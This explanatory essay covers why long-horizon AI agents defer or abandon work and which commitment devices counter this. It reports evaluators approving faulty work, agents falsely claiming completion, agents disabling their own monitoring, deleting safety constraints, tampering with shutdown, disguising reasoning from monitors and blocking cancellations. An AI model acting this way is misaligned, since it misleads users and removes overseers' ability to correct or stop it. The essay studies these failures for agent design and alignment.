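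Anthropic's March 2026 harness uses a separate agent to judge the work. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full description of the product. A generator then builds the product in sprints, one feature at a time. After each sprint, an evaluator opens the application in a browser, clicks through it like a user and grades it. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults.

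Before any code is written, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done and how to test it. The agreement for one level editor had 27 criteria. This is a commitment device in the strict sense because the generator cannot later lower the standard on its own.

Anthropic asked the harness and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a game that worked, although a wall blocked the player's way. The harness also cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent, about $200 by Prabaker and Wilson's account. This one comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features.

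The first evaluators found real faults, then reasoned that the faults were unimportant and approved the work. According to Prabaker and Wilson, some postponed bugs instead of requiring a fix, so an evaluator meant to prevent procrastination can also procrastinate. Anthropic's engineers improved the evaluator by reading its logs and rewriting its instructions over several rounds. They found this much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

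Even an imperfect evaluator can make a large difference over a long task. Suppose an agent tries to stop four times before it has finished, and each time there is a 30% chance that it wrongly confirms it is done. A restart loop will keep it working through all four attempts only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). With an evaluator that wrongly approves 10% of attempts, this rises to 66% (0.9⁴). The error rates are invented and the calculation treats each check as independent, but an evaluator that has misunderstood the task may make the same mistake every time.

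Anthropic later built a simpler evaluator into its coding product. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's /goals separates the agent that works* explains that the user sets a condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing, and a smaller model checks it whenever the agent tries to stop. OpenAI's version lets the working model decide whether it is done, though users can add an evaluator. In the article's opening example, an agent finished a code migration without compiling several pieces, and people noticed only days later. A condition that everything must compile would have exposed this when the agent tried to stop.

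Like a restart loop, this kind of evaluator acts only when the agent tries to stop. To catch deferral, it would also have to check at fixed intervals whether the migration had moved forward. The same checks could review the whole series of shortcuts in the code.

### Milestone rewards in training

Developers can also change what the model learns. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained agents for tasks on websites. Reinforcement learning often rewards an agent only if the whole task succeeds, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which early steps helped.

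Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide each task into subgoals. To open the first item on a to-do list, for example, the agent must log in, go to the list, review it and open the item. Another model learned to estimate the agent's progress, P, on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, the agent's reward was

r + α(P after the step − P before the step),

where r is the reward for completing the task and α sets the size of the bonus. A step that raises P from 0.33 to 0.50 earns a bonus of 0.17α, and a step that reverses this progress loses the same amount. If later rewards count in full, the bonuses over a run add up to α times the total change in P. The agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly reaching and undoing the same subgoal.

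The researchers tested the small open model Gemma3-12B on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 website tasks.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 6.4% |
| Imitation of example runs | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning without milestone rewards | about 35% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with milestone rewards | 43.0% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, and the milestones added about eight percentage points.

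If training rewarded an agent for each table it moved, the agent would have less reason to prefer a workaround just for its faster visible result. Part of the reward would also come earlier, which would reduce the effect of discounting. But these rewards would not help an agent that never finishes moving the first table, so they might not teach a habitual procrastinator to start.

Milestone rewards also changed how the agents failed. The share of runs that got stuck repeating actions fell from about 33% after imitation to 21%, but the share that stopped with a wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw this tendency in all their trained agents and attribute it to training that strongly rewards successful endings, so agents learn to try ending a task even when they are unsure. This fits the idea that training can cause premature completion, but they did not test it by changing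 the reward for ending.

Subgoals can help even without training. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 23.0% of the tasks by itself and 32.1% when it checked its progress against a list of subgoals at every step. With the list, it got stuck less often but stopped with a wrong result slightly more often.

### The costs of commitment

An agent can complete every item on a list without completing the task. When Wang and colleagues checked their subgoals against actual results, about 21% of the runs that met every subgoal failed the task, and about 40% of the successful runs had missed at least one subgoal. A strict checklist would therefore have accepted some failed runs and rejected many successful ones.

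*Interlock* (Hao, He et al., 2026) attributes failures of this kind to the connections between requirements. An agent may meet each requirement separately without making the parts work together. In the migration, every table could pass its own test while the payment system kept writing to the old database. The list would also need a test of the whole shop, such as placing an order and checking that it appears in the new database.

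A commitment device can also hold an agent to a plan after the reasons for the plan no longer apply. Early versions of Claude Code kept a to-do list, and the scaffold reminded the model of its goal every five turns because the model often forgot it. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* reports that later models treated the reminders as instructions to follow the list, even when they realized they should change course. Anthropic replaced the list with a more flexible tool. Prabaker and Wilson describe a similar problem with lists of several hundred features, which could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. The planner in the newer harness therefore left most technical details open.

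*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a plan's division into smaller tasks has become invalid, trying another plausible action rarely helps. The paper's agent instead checks the result, diagnoses what went wrong and can return to the larger goal to divide it differently. It beat two standard methods with every model and on every benchmark tested. In several settings, though, removing either the check or the diagnosis made it do worse than the simpler of those methods.

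People can decide in advance when to change plans. Wieber and Gollwitzer describe an experiment in which some participants planned to switch strategies if they received disappointing feedback, while others only aimed to use the best strategy. The first group gave up failing strategies more readily. An agent's instructions could similarly list conditions for stopping the migration, such as the user cancelling it or a trial run losing data.

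Some commitment devices become less useful as models improve. Anthropic describes every part of a harness as an assumption about what the model cannot do by itself. With Opus 4.6, its engineers removed the sprints and ran the evaluator only at the end, because the evaluator now helped only with work at the limit of the model's ability. An engineer told Behind the Craft that the Claude Code team had cut the product's standing instructions by 80% because fixed rules were limiting newer models.

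Removing supports is also risky. Heath and Anderson warn that many social supports are much easier to dismantle than to create. When Anthropic first tried to simplify its harness, it cut so much that performance fell, and the engineers could not tell which parts had mattered. They then removed one part at a time and checked the result. A device that prevents a rare failure will seem useless in most such tests, so developers need to test it over many runs before they discard it.

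The last drawback is over-persistence, in which an agent continues when it should stop or ask for help. If an agent cannot change a read-only folder, a loop that only checks whether the task is finished will keep sending the agent back until it exhausts its budget or finds a way around the restriction. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI considered over-persistence a possible explanation for such behaviour. A safer loop would also let the agent report that it is blocked and have an evaluator check the reason.

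Agents may still abandon their work after making a commitment. In Prabaker and Wilson's experiments, agents using Opus 4.6 were willing to discard a great deal of work and start again when their grades stopped improving.

### Causes and devices

The table shows how well each device is likely to counter each cause of procrastination. Many entries are inferred from how the device works, because developers have often tested several devices together rather than separately.

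| Cause or failure | Task list | Progress file | Deadline | Restart loop | Separate evaluator | Milestone rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost context | Largely | Largely | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Cyclic preferences | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Present bias or changing discount weights | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| No last session | No | No | Largely | No | No | No |
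| Trust in a successor | No | Partly, if it counts delays | Partly | No | No | No |
| Constant replanning | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Abandonment | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Premature completion | Partly | No | May worsen it | Partly | Largely | May worsen it |

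## Whether an agent would bind or change itself to stop deferring

Developers impose most commitment devices on their agents. An agent that foresaw its own deferral might also have a reason to set one up itself, as Ulysses did. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, discuss this for an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-level ability or more. Written out in steps, the argument is:

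1. The agent predicts that a later self will depart from its present plan.
2. It prefers the plan to what the later self would do.
3. It can restrict the later self's choices or alter its preferences, at an acceptable cost.
4. The later self cannot cheaply undo this.
5. The agent therefore has a reason to restrict or alter its later self.

A "later self" is the same agent at a later step. For a language-model agent, it is usually the next session.

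### Monday's plan and Tuesday's choice

In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, an agent will choose on Tuesday between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. It divides each reward by one plus the number of days it has to wait. On Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

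On Monday, ensuring that the agent will wait on Tuesday is worth 10 − 8 = 2, so an agent that foresees the problem would give up anything worth less than 2 for a lock. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to wait anyway. The lock can be a penalty for taking the 16, and the penalty only has to be slightly more than 1, because Tuesday's options differ by 1. But if the agent can remove the penalty on Tuesday by giving up less than 1, it will do so and take the 16.

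The agent could instead change its discount function so that it divides a reward t days away by 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the 16 available that day is worth 8, the 30 available the next day is worth 10, and the agent waits. Every later self gives each date the weight that Monday's self gave it, which meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. Unlike a lock, this change leaves later selves with no motive to escape.

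Self-binding can stop an agent from postponing a task forever, but neither method reduces the impatience in the agent's original plan. The agent with a β of 0.8 counts the database migration as 10 hours if it starts now and 9 if it starts next session. It would lock in a start next session, for a total of 11 hours, although starting now takes only 10. The geometric discounter that plans never to migrate would not bind itself, because it would keep to that plan anyway.

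### Foreseeing a delay

Current models predict their own behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran 12 models through nine kinds of test, one of which measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the actual rates. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves did just as well, at 0.28.

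The models also understated their own harmful behaviour compared with what they predicted for AI agents in general. None of the tests measured deferral, but a similar error about deferral would lead to long delays. An agent with a β of 0.8 that expects it to be 0.85 delays the migration until the last session, just as a naive agent does.

Agents are also overconfident about their success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), after doing its tasks, Gemini predicted a 77% success rate, but the actual rate was 22%. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. After failing, only some models lowered their estimates and made much better decisions. A record of past delays might therefore help some agents foresee the next one.

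Another model may make better predictions from that record than the agent itself. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a separate model the tested models' histories, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual rates, compared with 0.19 when the tested models predicted from their own histories.

An agent can be wrong about whether it will run again. A chatbot that promises a reminder tomorrow often can't act until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent models 293 requests for such later actions. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models failed in 45.9% of their responses, by making promises they couldn't keep or claiming to have already acted. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%.

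When the open models had no way to do what the user asked, telling them when they would run cut their failures almost in half, but it made no difference when they had a scheduler. Every model sometimes promised an action without calling the tool that would make it happen. Scheduling a task is one of the simplest ways for an agent to bind its later self, and these agents sometimes failed to do it even when they could.

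Agents might get better at predicting their own behavior. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that intelligent systems may generally come to model themselves, because they have to deal with other agents that model them.

### Preferring the plan

Miller and Yampolskiy treat it as true by definition that the agent prefers its present plan. A utility function already specifies how much each future date matters, so an agent that maximizes it cannot accept a later self weighing those dates differently. This reasoning assumes the agent has a single utility function.

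*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open models and found that, in nearly all cases, one ranking plus random error could not explain their choices. On moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved like a mixture of almost five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had one. If a coding agent is such a mixture, it may use one ranking in the session that sets a lock and another in the session the lock binds, which would make it unclear whose plan the lock protects.

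Dislike of tedious work could also weaken the agent's preference for the plan. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task and then had to do the one they chose. They tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, and this gap was larger in more capable models. Moving tables between databases is fairly tedious, so an agent might write "migrate next session" because the user expects a plan, yet not prefer the plan strongly enough to set a lock.

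### Making the change last

An agent that wants its later self to follow a plan may still not change its own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest three possible reasons: its creators may have prevented such changes, the change might damage its other goals, or it might wait until humans can no longer control it. It could also bind its later self in other ways, such as by reducing that self's intelligence or information so that following the old plan seems safer than making a new one.

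Miller and Yampolskiy recognize that a less intelligent self may make poor decisions. A coding agent could similarly limit its next session by deleting all new feature requests from its notes, leaving only the migration. But it might also delete a message cancelling the migration.

The later self may respond with countermeasures. In Miller and Yampolskiy's most exotic example, an AI whose preferences depend on elapsed time travels close to the speed of light to change how much time passes for it. A coding agent whose preferences depend on the number of sessions could get a similar effect just by editing its session counter.

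In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model works under. Across 54 runs, none of the instructions mentioned deferral. The two Claude models always declared that they had finished, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o did so in one of nine runs, and was still rewriting after 101 versions in a run that Stroganov extended. GPT-4o described its fiftieth version as a significant improvement, although that version kept the previous one's structure and mostly replaced adjectives and section labels.

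Broad values such as honesty persisted through these rewrites, but about 30% of the words in each of GPT-4o's prompts were new. A specific rule such as "start the migration by session 3" might not survive that much revision. Stroganov mainly examined the text of the prompts, so the models' behaviour may have been less stable than the values written in them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in early experiments with agents that rewrite their own code, some agents deleted their safety constraints to work faster. An agent could delete a rule against deferral just as easily for the same reason. To be reliable, such a rule therefore has to be one that only the user or the scaffold can change.

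### Selves that distrust each other

An agent can also need to bind itself when its preferences never change. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a post on LessWrong, describes Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't trust himself to work hard the next day, even after a good night's sleep. So he stays up late, and does the same the next night.

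Like Lattimore and Hutter, the post describes a game between successive selves, but in the post's game all the players want the same total reward. Each chooses the best action given what it expects its successors to do. They can all predict one another correctly and still end up with a poor result.

For an example with two selves, suppose the migration takes two five-hour sessions. Once finished, the new database saves 15 hours of later work, but a half-finished migration saves nothing.

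| First session | Second session | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Moves half the tables | Finishes | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Moves half the tables | Abandons the migration | −5 |
| Does not start | Does not start | 0 |

If the first session gives the second a probability p of finishing, starting saves an expected 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5 hours. Starting is worthwhile only if p is above one half. At p = 0.4, starting loses an hour on average, so the first session doesn't start.

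Once half the tables have moved, however, the second session can spend five hours to save 15. If it serves the goal, it will finish the migration, so the first session's forecast is too pessimistic. No session discovers this because none inherits a half-finished migration. This pattern is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because it relies on the second session choosing badly in a situation that never arises. According to the post, that standard is too strict, because people sometimes carry out threats that harm themselves.

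The work goes undone here because agents trust their successors too little, whereas in the procrastination paradox it goes undone because they trust them too much. A lock that forced the second session to finish would raise p to 1, so the first session would gain 5 hours by starting.

The post's own conjecture is a shared identity, a self-image that each self respects and expects the others to respect. For example, a recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because sobriety has become part of who she is, without calculating how one drink would affect her later choices. In a coding agent, a rule such as "finish any migration you find half done" could serve as this shared identity. A log of earlier sessions following the rule would give the agent more reason to trust other sessions to follow it than the rule alone would.

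### Stepping back during long tasks

An agent that revises its preferences to stop deferring might also revise preferences that its developers wanted to keep. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry et al., 2024) proposes one way this could happen. An agent on a long task sometimes needs to reconsider whether its current subgoal still deserves priority. It can do this by considering what would happen if its priorities were different. If it also considers what would happen if the values its developers gave it were different, and its preferences are unstable, it may abandon those values.

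An earlier post, also called *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, distinguishes alignment meant to survive an AI's reflection on its values from alignment that is not. It proposes testing whether the habit of stepping back spreads from long tasks to other areas, and how hard it is to keep an AI from having "forbidden thoughts" that would help with its work.

Lucassen and colleagues tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that stepping back and preference instability both increased with capability. Some preference changes could be useful. An agent that removed a cycle from its preferences might stop deferring in the self-torturer's way, but it would have to give up at least one preference, and it could do this in more than one way. An agent that keeps taking shortcuts in the shop's code could decide that the next shortcut is not worth taking, or that unmaintainable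 code is acceptable. Either change would make its preferences consistent, but only the first would help the user.

Those models are now far out of date. *AI Revealed Preferences* found fewer cycles in more capable models, so newer agents may have less to repair, but that does not show whether their other preferences would survive reflection. Stroganov's results are somewhat reassuring, since the stated values survived more than 100 revisions, but the models were not working on a long task that those values were obstructing.

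*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that alignment can shift over a limited series of updates, and considers what happens over longer series an open question. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* argues that a capable model might reinterpret its goals after asking how they would apply if it ran the world. It also gives reasons for hope, including that developers train models to follow users' goals. The path from long tasks to changed values that Lucassen and colleagues describe therefore remains a hypothesis.

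### Finishing the task and accepting correction

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that persistence makes an agent useful, but extreme persistence leads it to resist correction. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, explains that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal, because the agent is less likely to achieve it after it stops pursuing it. Yet the people in charge may need to change the goal because they specified it badly, the agent learned it wrongly, or their wishes changed. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites experiments in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

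Suppose users order 100 migrations and later try to cancel five that were mistakes. An agent with fixed goals completes all 100. An agent that reconsiders freely drops the five mistakes but also abandons 19 migrations the users still want. With these invented numbers, the second agent is better only if completing an unwanted migration does more than about four times as much harm as abandoning a wanted one. That is plausible if the migration permanently deletes data, but less so if the user can restore a backup.

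A better arrangement would bind the agent against its own changes of mind but still let users correct it. For example, the scaffold could require the migration to start by session 3 and let only the user move or cancel that deadline. The agent learns something new about what the user wants from a cancellation, but not from its own reluctance to start.

Hudson proposes a way to make a goal itself open to correction. The agent gets the option of refusing any update to its goal at no cost. It then earns, for each action, the value that the action would have if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose a finished migration is worth 20 and takes 10 hours of work, so it has a net value of 10. There is a 20% chance that the user will cancel before work begins, and the agent could spend an hour blocking the user's messages. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

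| What the agent does | Original goal | Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Migrates and would refuse a cancellation | 10 | 10 |
| Migrates and would accept a cancellation | 8 | 10.1 |
| Blocks messages and would refuse a cancellation | 9 | 9 |
| Blocks messages and would accept a cancellation | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best by migrating and accepting any cancellation. Hudson proves that, for a broad class of goals, this change makes the agent accept updates without performing worse at its task. The change also produced the intended behaviour in simple grid worlds. Making the change only through language models' instructions greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

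Hudson's method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking messages if doing so has no downside for the agent, and it requires the agent to predict the value of its actions well. It also keeps the agent's approach to the task the same as under its original goal, so an agent that would have deferred the migration will still defer it unless something else sets a deadline.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests making the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it treats a correction as evidence of what people want. Hudson objects that this works only if the agent is already trying to serve those people. Uncertainty could also encourage deferral, since an agent that is never sure what the user wants can always wait for another instruction.

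It is hard to bind an agent to a task without making it resist correction. The agent receives both distractions and corrections as text, and a request to stop could come from the user, a web page or an earlier session's notes. An agent trained to ignore reasons for stopping may also ignore the user's. The scaffold can help by requiring that cancellations come through a channel that only the user can write to.

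The agent could also use that channel to defer. In every session, it could ask whether the user would like the newest feature first, and a user comparing a one-hour feature with a ten-hour migration might keep agreeing. Hudson warns of a related problem, in which an agent rewarded for accepting shutdown deliberately triggers shutdown requests. The scaffold could show the user how many times the agent has already postponed the migration before the user answers.

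If the user cancels halfway through the migration, stopping immediately may leave the shop's data split between two databases. The agent should be able to restore the old database first, but an agent resisting correction might also say "I just need to finish this." The user could agree to a recovery procedure in advance, and the scaffold could stop the agent if it departed from the procedure or exceeded a time limit.
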